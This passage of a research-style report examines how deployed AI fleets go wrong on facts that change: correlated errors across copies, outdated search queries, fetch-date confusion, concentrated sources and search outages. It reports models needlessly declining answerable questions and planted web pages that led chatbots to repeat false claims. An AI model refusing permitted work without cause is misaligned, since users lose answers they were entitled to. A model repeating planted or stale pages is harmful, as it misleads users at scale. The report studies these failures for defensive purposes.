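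An operator could instead have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. When Moon tried this, the software beat the one-line instruction at a threshold of 50%, but only after Moon adjusted the confidence scores using the same questions as the test. When the adjustment was learned from a different set of questions, the software did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%. For facts that change, the software could also multiply the confidence by the estimated chance that the fact is still true, though no study here tested that combination.

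Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe another method in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, but it is less relevant than it sounds. They trained models to keep later knowledge out of answers set in the past. If the prompt sets the date as May 2015 and asks about Twitter, the answer shouldn't mention Elon Musk's purchase in 2022. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on critiques, written by GPT-5.4, that pointed out facts in a draft answer from after the date in the prompt.

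On questions about single events, the smaller Qwen model revealed the later outcome 76.75% of the time before this training and 0.75% after it. The larger model's rate fell from 69.8% to 5.8%. Without such training, GPT-5.4 revealed the outcome in 22% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%. The training cut average leakage across this task and a second one, writing encyclopedia-style text, by 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger.

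In these tests, the models had already learned the later fact and had to leave it out, whereas a model with stale knowledge lacks the later fact because it isn't in the training data. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether their training helps a model judge if a remembered fact is still true.

### A thousand copies, each 90% sure

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. A thousand copies each answer a question about who runs a certain company, and all give the same name with 90% confidence. All 1,000 answers are right if the company has kept its chief executive and wrong if it has replaced her. On average 900 answers would be right, but the actual number can only be 1,000 or 0.

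If the same 1,000 copies each answer a question about a different, unrelated fact, and each copy is again 90% sure, about 100 answers will be wrong. The number will nearly always be between 80 and 120.

| | Same fact | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | 9.5 |
| Chance that more than 150 are wrong | 10% | less than one in a million |
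| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | 10% | practically zero |

Calibration is equally good in both cases because it describes how well confidence matches accuracy over many facts, not how errors are distributed across copies. In the first section's formula, copies that repeat the same remembered fact have an error correlation of 1, so the 1,000 copies provide no more evidence than one.

Elbadry and colleagues explain that a model gives the same outdated answer each time they sample it, so methods that treat agreement as a sign of reliability will rate the answer as reliable.

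Calibration is still useful. A user who sees "90%" instead of "100%" knows that a check may be worthwhile. If every copy reported 65% confidence in a fact with a 5% monthly rate of change, an operator could decide in advance not to let 1,000 agents act on it. The operator would have to consider the whole fleet, because a 10% risk may be acceptable when one agent sends one letter but unacceptable when 1,000 agents would send the same wrong letter on the same day.

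Facts that look unrelated can also go out of date together. When a new government takes office, thousands of answers about ministers and their policies may become wrong within a week. Answers about many officials in one country are therefore more likely to go wrong together than answers about a mix of geography, sport and chemistry. The copies also share the same estimates of how long facts stay true. If turnover among chief executives has doubled since training, every copy will be too confident that the chief executives it remembers still hold their jobs.

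### When every copy is too cautious

Using the same threshold in every copy can produce the opposite error. Suppose all the copies know today's date, can't search, and decline to answer when the chance that a fact still holds falls below 75%. For facts with a 5% monthly rate of change, the chance falls below 75% about five and three-quarter months after the cutoff. Every copy that answered questions about these facts one day will decline them the next, although almost nothing has changed overnight. Copies that don't know the date use the average chance of 65%, so they would decline these questions from the day of release.

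The fleet is right to decline a question if the facts have changed, but if they haven't, every user goes without an answer that the model could have given. On Zhang and Choi's 322 questions, GPT-4 declined 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. It didn't indicate how often each answer was likely to change, so users couldn't tell a sensible refusal from a needless one.

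Moon's results suggest how easily an operator could cause this by accident. When the models had to answer every question, each got between 35% and 61% right. With the extra line, they answered only about 9%. Even if all of those answers were right, the models must have declined roughly a quarter or more of all the questions despite being able to answer them. Moon also cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions under a threshold of just 10%. These were trivia questions, so the figures reflect answers lost to caution in general, not to caution about dates. But an operator who put such a line in the system prompt could make the whole fleet decline the same questions.

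Telling the copies to search when in doubt avoids some refusals, but it can also make them answer questions that have no answer and use more tokens. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer (*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2026). Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the models correctly declined to answer 54.7% of the time without search and 47.7% with it. Search also doubled the tokens used per correct response from 382 to 765, in a measure that counts the text processed plus an added amount for each search.

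Instructions that encouraged the models to hold back raised the second figure by an average of 11.5 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points. That is a much better tradeoff than the one seen with Moon's models, perhaps because these models were larger and could search. But the test had little to do with changing facts. When Xie and colleagues replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%.

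Training can also make searching automatic. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that Search-R1, a model rewarded for correct final answers, searched for every question, including those it could answer from memory. Copies of such a model would not need to estimate how long a fact stays true, but their operator would pay for every search, even one for the capital of France.

An operator can look for shared overcaution by testing the model on both facts that have changed and similar facts that haven't, because a model that declines to answer anything would get a perfect score on a test of only changed facts.

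## Searching for current information

A model that searches the web can answer from pages written after its training cutoff, but an outdated assumption can cause errors at most steps of the search. The model has to notice that it needs to search and then write a query. A search engine ranks pages and returns a few. The model reads them and, where they disagree, decides which to believe.

Suppose that in October 2026 someone asks an assistant, "Who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often?" The example comes from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The award goes to sound engineers as well as performers, and until February 2024 two engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, shared the record with four wins each. Training data that ends in 2023 would show the tie, so a model trained on it needs to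 search to answer correctly.

### Noticing that a question needs a search

Chatbots don't search by default. Searching is slow and expensive, so companies use automated systems to decide which questions call for it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. The previous section gave a rule for making that decision, but real assistants seem to rely partly on the wording of the question. That could be a problem for the Grammy question, because nothing in its wording suggests that the answer may have changed.

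Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five inexpensive commercial models 200 questions about well-known facts and 200 about news from 17–18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about well-known facts. Mistral Small used search on only 39 of 191 news questions but answered 38 of those 39 correctly, so the tool worked well when the model used it.

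More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", and only one of the other questions did. The researchers gave a model a point for searching and answering correctly, and usually took one away if it didn't search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.83–0.85 on news questions with a time word and 0.57–0.58 on those without. Part of that gap may come from harder searches, since the score also depends on the final answer. But a model is probably less likely to search when asked a question like the one about the Grammys than when asked one that includes "in 2026".

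In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic tested how often its models searched when asked about the 2026 American midterm elections. It wrote more than 200 questions, each worded three ways. Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. All three published examples contain the year 2026, so they are easy to recognise as questions about current events. Anthropic measured only whether the models searched, not whether they then answered correctly.

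Sonnet 4.6 also searches often on everyday requests. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 requests from real users to four models. They then had AI models grade the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. For the requests on which a model had searched, they also graded its answers with search turned off:

| Model | Requests that led to a search | Accuracy with search off | Accuracy with search on |
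|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Sonnet searched on 95% of election questions, but it also searched on 83% of ordinary requests, so this is weak evidence that it can tell which questions need a search. Searching also didn't make its answers more accurate. The grades are rough, though, since people's scores came within one point of the AI graders' scores only 67–77% of the time.

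The operator's instructions have some effect on how often a model searches, but the choice of model mattered more when Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions written for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.3-chat. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 requests instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 instead of 140.

### How a wrong year gets into the query

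Before searching, the model condenses the request into a short query. Nearly 80% of the requests that Amani and colleagues studied had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the resulting queries had fewer than 15. The model keeps only some of the request's content and can add terms of its own, including the wrong year.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, have reported that the agent searches with the wrong year. In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), a user asked for best practices for a Cursor folder without mentioning a year, and the agent searched for "Cursor IDE best practices 2024", though it was 2025. In *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking*, another user reported that the agent often uses the wrong year, and gave the example of a query about monitoring software that ended in "2024".

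A model that assumes it is 2023 might look up the Grammy record by searching for "most Album of the Year wins 2023". The search engine would favour pages from 2023, and those pages would report the tie. The model would then have several web pages that match its memory of the record and its assumption about the year.

That agreement tells the model almost nothing about the date. Suppose it is 80% sure that the year is 2023 and gives 2026 the other 20%, so the odds are four to one. It searches without naming a year and finds ten pages, none of them later than 2023. If it is 2023, this result is certain. If it is 2026, suppose the chance of finding nothing newer is 5%. The odds for 2023 become

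$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1}{0.05}=80.$$

But if the query contained "2023", the model would probably get ten old pages in either year. The second fraction is then close to 1, so the odds should stay at four to one. A model that overlooks the year in its own query will become far too confident.

The mistake can also carry over into later queries. Assistants often search several times for one request, and Amani and colleagues found that later queries reuse more words from earlier results and contain more exact dates and names. After reading about the tie, the model might search for "Tom Coyne Serban Ghenea Grammy record", which contains no year but would still tend to return old pages.

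Some models may also search mainly to confirm answers they already have. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes research from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu on BrowseComp, a test of multi-step web research. Leading search agents mostly used the web for confirmation, and did much worse when they had to find answers they didn't already have. Searching for confirmation works badly when a fact has changed, because old pages supporting the old answer are easy to find.

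Putting today's date in the prompt is the obvious way to prevent outdated queries. In *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user of Google's API complained that the model described the 2025 Super Bowl as a future event, even with search, and another user recommended adding the date to the system instructions. An operator could also use ordinary software to flag any query containing a past year the user didn't mention.

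### How much search helps

Hu and colleagues built a set of tests called TREK to find out where searches go wrong. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets. FreshQA supplied 49 questions that require combining several facts, and InfoDeepSeek supplied 31 that require several rounds of searching. The other 64 came from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. They tested 13 models set to reason at length, and search improved the accuracy of all of them:

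| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 15.3% | 17.4% |

The difficulty varied a lot between datasets. With search, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 85.7% of FreshQA questions but only 54.7% of SealQA questions. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models in the table date from early 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of later models.

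GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but between 36.1% and 43.1% with Tavily, DuckDuckGo or Anthropic's search, which is worse than it scored without search. Qwen3.8-27B improved with every search tool. A company that connects a strong model to a different search engine should therefore check that searching helps.

### Finding the step that failed

A model may give a wrong answer because it never found the right page, or because it found that page but relied on a different one. To distinguish these cases, Hu and colleagues checked what each search had returned and then ran the model again with different pages.

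They first checked whether the search results included the pages known to contain the answer. If any were missing, an AI judge checked whether other results contained the same information. If none did, the judge read the queries. Queries that missed the point of the question counted as a query failure, and reasonable queries that returned nothing useful counted as a retrieval failure.

They then gave the model only the pages known to contain the answer. If it still answered wrongly, they called the error one of interpretation, such as misreading a table. If it answered correctly, they ran it again with those pages plus everything the original search had returned. A wrong answer this time meant the other pages had distracted it. They ran this second check even when the search had failed, so one wrong answer could have two causes.

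Two people reviewed the method's verdicts on 94 failures and largely agreed with them. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved an error after retrieval, and 27.8% involved an error in the query or the retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Most of the errors after retrieval were cases of distraction.

These models usually found the page they needed, because their search tool was good and they could search repeatedly. But a search for a fast-changing fact also returns outdated pages. For the Grammy question, the results might include one page with the current record and five with the tie. The model has to identify the five pages as older, rather than count them as evidence against the current one. Improving the search engine doesn't help if the right page is already in the results and the model relies on the others.

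The samples are small. The benchmark marked 43 of GPT-5.4's answers and 51 of Gemini's as wrong, but the paper's percentages and significance tests correspond to 18 and 26 reviewed failures. The researchers excluded cases where the reference answer or the grading was at fault. About three-quarters of the faulty reference answers had once been correct but were out of date. The accuracy figures in the table therefore probably understate how well the models did.

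The finding also applies only to favourable conditions. Both models used OpenAI's search, since Gemini's own tool doesn't reveal its results. For questions from FreshQA and SealQA, the prompt stated the year the answer should reflect, which removed the most likely cause of outdated queries. An agent that isn't given a date, or GPT-5.4 with a search tool that lowers its score, might fail at the query or retrieval step much more often.

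### When the newest page is wrong

If old pages are the problem, a model could simply trust the newest one. Hu and colleagues found that this rule would do very well on two earlier benchmarks, because nearly all of the misleading pages in them were older than the correct ones. Real search results are less tidy. For the Grammy question, they might include these pages:

| Date on the page | Claim | Problem |
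|---|---|---|
| before February 2024 | Coyne and Ghenea are tied with four wins | out of date |
| 2026 | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists | answers a narrower question |
| 2026 (republished) | Coyne and Ghenea are tied | old claim with a new date |
| 2026 | John Hanes holds the record with six wins | invented |

Choosing the newest page rules out only the first page. The page about Taylor Swift is the hardest to reject because it is recent and accurate. A model could easily mistake it for an update to the record, even though it leaves out the engineers. The rule also fails on the republished page, whose date shows when someone posted it, not when anyone last checked the claim.

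To measure how much each kind of page matters, Hu and colleagues turned off search and gave models fixed sets of pages. They kept the number of misleading pages and the total length roughly the same and changed only the mix. They also tested a filter, in which the model first judges every page for relevance and reliability and then answers from those it kept:

| Pages provided | GPT-5.4 mini | With filter | Qwen3.8-27B | With filter |
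|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – |
| Correct and outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Also pages that answer a different question | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Also republished and invented pages | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages alone cost the models only about 6 points. Pages that answered a different question cost GPT-5.4 mini another 9 points but Qwen only 2. The largest drop came from the republished and invented pages. (Pages that someone plants deliberately to mislead many copies are a subject for the next section.)

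When the web addresses were visible, the filter recovered all of the loss from these pages for GPT-5.4 mini and most of it for Qwen. But the researchers had given the false pages obviously suspicious addresses, such as "totally-real-news.info", and real misinformation is often harder to spot. With only outdated pages, filtering made almost no difference. Sorting the pages by relevance and date before the model read them didn't help much in any of the settings. For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two scores for the filter with addresses visible, 19.8% and 41.4%, so it is unclear whether filtering helped that model.

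The models' answers depended heavily on the dates and web addresses attached to pages. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The position of the correct page and the number of outdated pages made no clear difference.

### Which date the model looks at

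A page can have several dates, including when it was written, when it was last edited and when a search tool fetched it. The fetch date doesn't show how old the content is. If a tool fetched the current version of a page yesterday and fetches an old copy today, the old copy has the later fetch date.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are confused by older and newer versions of the same page. The study used two versions of each of 595 Wikipedia pages and asked about a date when the newer version was correct. For example, one question asked for ice hockey player Jordan Harris's team on 16 July 2025. The older version gave the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one gave the Boston Bruins. The prompt included the date of each version, so the models had the information they needed to choose between them.

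The researchers then added fetch dates of 16 and 17 July. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expected answer for 77.1% of the pages when the newer version had the date that matched the question, and for 28.3% when the older version had it. Swapping the dates in this way lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 points across the five open models tested. In a follow-up on 128 other pages, the swap still lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by fetch date. Fetch dates months after the date in the question had much less effect, so the models seem to favor dates that match or nearly match the question.

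With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-35B lost 11.1 points from the swap instead of 30.1. But Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons before answering, still lost 51.8.

Oh and colleagues also tested two models from September 2026, and the swap hardly affected them. On the 128 Wikipedia pages, GPT-6 Astra lost at most 1.2 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at most 2.3, which could be chance. On 128 invented records, both answered every question correctly at a high reasoning setting. At a low setting, Fable lost 14.1 points, mostly because it gave longer answers that didn't match the expected wording. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the choice between two versions of a page that the models were given.

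Ordinary software can make this choice if it can identify two texts as versions of the same page. When Oh and colleagues asked about the earlier date and gave the models only the latest version available by then, accuracy was 15 to 31 points higher than when the models received both versions without fetch dates. But this rule can discard a later correction.

Some search tools can also filter results by date. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) used such tools to test agents as writing assistants. A filter set to the past year would remove most of the old pages about the Grammy tie, but it would keep the republished one. It would also remove old pages that are still correct, such as the text of an unamended law. If the model sets the filter and assumes the wrong year, it can exclude every current page, so the software should take the date from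 a clock.

### Knowing when a page stopped applying

The date a page was written doesn't show how long its claims stayed true. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policies in which the right answer had changed. They picked questions that a model answered correctly from memory, gave it a one-line summary of the outdated advice, and asked again.

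When the models weren't told to trust the document, the outdated advice overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a later model than the one in TREK.

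An operator might well tell a model to trust the pages it finds over its own outdated memory. This works when the page is current, since the four open models tested with up-to-date documents followed them 97–100% of the time. But when the page is out of date, the instruction can make the model abandon a correct answer for an older one. It would be safer to ask the model to check whether a page still applies before relying on it.

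That check is much easier if the page gives an end date. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues could establish when the old advice stopped applying. For each case, they gave four models the same document with two current dates, one before the change and one after. The models rarely changed their answers enough when they had only the dates of the document and the question. When the researchers added the date on which the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

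Few web pages give an end date for their information, because the author usually doesn't know when it will change. Laws, medical guidelines and software documentation are the best candidates for adding one, since a new version often names the version it replaces. Search software could label the old version as replaced before passing it to the model.

When pages have no end dates, software can still rank newer ones higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on sets of one current and two outdated documents, using a score that combined relevance and recency. With this ranking, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could move outdated documents to the top.

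When software detects that a page has expired, it should probably remove the page instead of leaving the decision to the model. In another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, models sometimes recognised that a document was outdated or doubtful and still followed it in their answers.

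## When every copy relies on the same sources

Web search gives a model facts from after its training cutoff, but its copies still aren't independent, because they now rely on the same supply of pages instead of the same memory. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek each used their own platform's search engine, which returned on average between 5 and 14 pages per query. A mistake on one of those pages can reach many copies at once.

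Suppose a government raises a visa fee from £100 to £120 on 1 October 2026. A travel company has 10,000 copies of a model answering customers' questions, and the model's training data ended when the fee was £90. Search could lead all the copies to a wrong fee in four ways:

| Cause | What the copies read | Fee they give |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated index or cache | the official page as it was in September | £100 |
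| Concentrated ranking | a popular travel blog with a typing error | £210 |
| Planted page | a false fee posted by a firm that sells visa help | £300 |
| Search outage | nothing, so they answer from memory | £90 |

Comparing the copies' answers wouldn't expose any of these errors, because the copies would agree.

### Outdated indexes and caches

A search engine answers queries from an index, which stores what its crawler found when it last visited each page. A search tool may also keep a cache, a temporary copy of a page or of a query's results, to avoid fetching the same thing twice. When the government updates its fee page, the index holds the old version until the crawler returns, and a cache can hold it for longer.

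Every copy that reads the saved page becomes wrong the moment the fee changes. The copies may recover at different times if caches on different servers expire at different times. For a while some would answer £100 and others £120, and that disagreement is the operator's best chance of noticing the error. A customer who opens the link and sees a different figure can also notice, as can the visa office, which can ask the search engine to crawl the page again. The travel company can clear its own cache but not its search provider's.

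Outsiders can seldom tell a cached result from a fresh one. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) recorded which pages AI search services cited on 4, 5 and 6 June 2026. The citations were identical on the first two days, but about two-thirds of them changed on the third. Either caching or a fault in the data collection could explain the identical citations, and Tannenbaum couldn't determine which it was.

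### When most copies read the same few pages

A search engine's ranking can lead many copies to make the same error even if its index is up to date. The copies read the pages ranked at the top, so a mistake on one of those pages reaches most copies.

To put a number on this, suppose that each copy relies on one page and that a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the copies rely on page *i*. The chance that two copies rely on the same page is

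$$H=\sum_i s_i^2.$$

If each page is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that both copies are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=Hp+(1-H)p^2=p^2+Hp(1-p).$$

This is the first section's formula for two copies failing together, with *H* in place of the error correlation ρ. However large the fleet, it is worth at most 1/*H* independent copies. Here are two ways for the copies to divide among ten pages, if each page has a 10% chance of being wrong:

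| Share of copies on each page | *H* | Most independent copies | Chance that two copies are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every page | 0.10 | 10 | 1.9% |
| 60% on one, 20% on another, 2.5% on each of the rest | 0.41 | 2.5 | 4.6% |

A single copy of the model is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Real pages often contain information copied from one another, which makes joint errors more likely than the formula predicts. Joint errors could be less likely if a copy of the model reads several pages and notices a conflict.

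Competition regulators measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, applied it to news outlets in 76 countries. In the median country, citations by AI systems were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as the outlets' web traffic. For Gemini, this means two citations picked at random are about twice as likely to come from the same outlet as two visits by readers. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer cites only a few sources.

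Other studies use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every website gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of them. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covered four kinds of product from January to March 2026 and found an average of 0.715, ranging from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google's AI Mode. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that a small number of news outlets received most of the citations from all three providers it examined, and that citations from OpenAI's models were the most unequally distributed. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from users, ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's.

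*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All six had lower Gini coefficients than Google and Bing, meaning their sources were less concentrated, though the difference was statistically clear only for some of them. This doesn't contradict Carragher's result, because he compared citations with what people visit rather than with search results. AI search may be less concentrated than ordinary search and still more concentrated than people's reading.

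None of these figures shows whether copies that receive the same question use the same pages. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, come closer. In July 2026 they sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States. The questions all called for a list, such as a set of products or foods. For each pair of runs, the researchers divided the number of websites that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in either:

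| Assistant | Gini coefficient over all questions | Websites shared by two runs of one question | Runs that list the same item first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.81 | 54% | 72% |
| Gemini | 0.76 | 38% | 66% |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 85% | 66% |

Of the three services, Perplexity spread its citations most evenly across websites, but its repeated runs on the same question also had the most websites in common. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly citations are spread, could therefore mislead an operator looking for the service least prone to joint errors. Part of the gap between Perplexity and the other two services comes from the counting, since the researchers counted every site that Perplexity displayed but only the sites that the others cited. Perplexity also varied its searches less, using a single query throughout for 298 of the 400 combinations of question and country,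 compared with 2 for ChatGPT.

Copies that use the same pages can still give different answers. When two ChatGPT runs used the same query and cited the same websites, their lists scored 0.82 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. But when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, Perplexity gave the same three in all 100 runs. It never mentioned Kambala, which ChatGPT and Gemini listed first every time. The study measured whether answers agreed, not whether they were right, so we can't get a value for ρ from it.

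A ranking error can spread as quickly as the search engine updates its ranking, and it lasts until someone corrects the page or the engine demotes it. The blog's owner or a careful reader might spot the wrong visa fee. But Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite, so users who check the links may never see the page with the mistake.

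### How far different assistants share sources

If every assistant used the same pages, a mistake on one of them would also affect more than one company's assistants. In practice, different assistants appear to cite very few of the same pages. Tannenbaum put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on the same day. In 85% of comparisons, two assistants had no cited page in common, and the average overlap was 0.8% for pages and 2.7% for websites. One assistant's citations on adjacent days were about 42 times as similar as two assistants' citations on the same day. The exact figures may not apply to other topics, because all the questions were about software for tracking visibility in AI search. The benchmark belongs to Tannenbaum's company, Aiso Boost.

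*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI services mostly cite different websites from those ordinary search returns. On 1,000 requests for product rankings, the websites cited overlapped with Google's top ten by 4% for GPT-4o and 15% for Perplexity, with Claude and Gemini in between.

For news, the assistants have more in common. Carragher ranked outlets by how often each assistant cited them, and the rankings of two assistants typically had a correlation of 0.65. Each assistant's ranking had a correlation of about 0.51 with web traffic. If popularity alone explained the similarity, the correlation between two assistants' rankings would be about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26. The assistants therefore seem to favour some of the same outlets for reasons other than popularity.

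Two assistants can cite different articles from the same newspaper, so they can rank outlets similarly even if they cite few of the same pages. They can also repeat the same error from different pages. If a hundred websites reprint a news agency's mistaken report, two assistants that cite different reprints would both repeat the mistake. An operator who uses several models to get independent answers should therefore check where a claim originated as well as which page each model cited.

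### A planted page about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that didn't exist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it. Futurism reports that the chatbots sometimes noted that the claim might be a joke.

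Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic. That helps explain why assistants from two companies repeated the same page, even though their citations usually overlap little. Search engines have many pages to choose from on a popular subject, but on an obscure one they may all find the same page because it is the only one.

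GPT-4o's rankings are less stable for obscure names than for well-known ones, whether or not the evidence is false. Chen and colleagues swapped the names of two products or firms throughout the model's search results and asked it to rank them again. Items moved by an average of 2.6 places when the names were well known and 4.6 when they were obscure. Shuffling the results without changing any names moved them by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so most of the difference comes from this instability and doesn't show that models also rely more on false pages when the topic is obscure.

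The hot-dog claim was harmless, but companies have an obvious reason to publish pages that favour them. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain told *Scientific American* about a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first.

News coverage of the hoax apparently gave xAI's Grok better pages to draw on. In a comment dated 25 February on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), an anonymous reader quoted a Grok answer that called the article deliberately fake and described the experiment. This is one reader's report about one assistant, and it doesn't show whether answers from ChatGPT and Gemini were also corrected, or whether Google or OpenAI changed anything in response.

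A false visa fee wouldn't make the news, so the visa office or a customer who paid the wrong amount would have to notice it and persuade the website's host or the search engine to remove the page. Until then, every copy that found the page could repeat the error, and cached versions could outlast the original.

False pages can also appear without anyone intending to deceive. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The researchers didn't measure how many contained errors. But if a website publishes a model's outdated answer as a new article, search can return that answer, now with a recent date, to every copy.

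### When search fails and memory returns

If a search service breaks down, every copy that depends on it loses access within minutes. The search tool returns an error or an empty list. The copies in the visa example could then answer from their training data and give the fee as £90, which no current official page lists.

*WideSearch* (2025), a test of agents that gather information from many pages, reports that models sometimes used their internal knowledge when the search engine found nothing relevant. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), by contrast, an agent whose searches all failed gave an empty answer, although the same model without tools might have answered correctly from memory. A search outage could therefore produce thousands of unnecessary refusals or identical outdated answers.

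Users may not notice outdated answers. When Amani and colleagues turned search off, accuracy fell for three of their four models, but the answers usually stayed on topic. On a scale up to 5, relevance went from 4.24 to 4.18 for Grok-4.3 and from 3.74 to 3.48 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, and it rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only GPT-5.3-chat had a large drop, from 4.06 to 3.26. Missing links aren't a reliable warning either, because in tests by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website even in normal use.

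The operator should be able to see the failure in the error logs, unless the software hides it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a test in which a model's service rejected every request because of one wrong setting. The surrounding program caught the error and carried on, so every task failed after a single call while the log looked plausible. A program written the same way would also hide a search failure.

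It is unclear how commercial assistants have behaved during real search outages, or whether they told users they were answering from memory. The experiments show that a model can fall back on memory when search fails, but not how often this happens in deployed products, where the provider's software may add its own notice.

When the service comes back after an outage, new answers improve at once. But customers who already received the wrong fee still have it, and so do any records that agents wrote during the outage.

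### Gradual staleness and sudden errors

The facts stored in a model's weights go out of date slowly, and an operator who knows the training cutoff can estimate how many are stale. Suppose a fleet answers questions about 1,000 facts, each with a 5% monthly rate of change. Without search, about 49 of them go out of date in the first month after the cutoff, or one or two a day. After nine months, about 360 are out of date.

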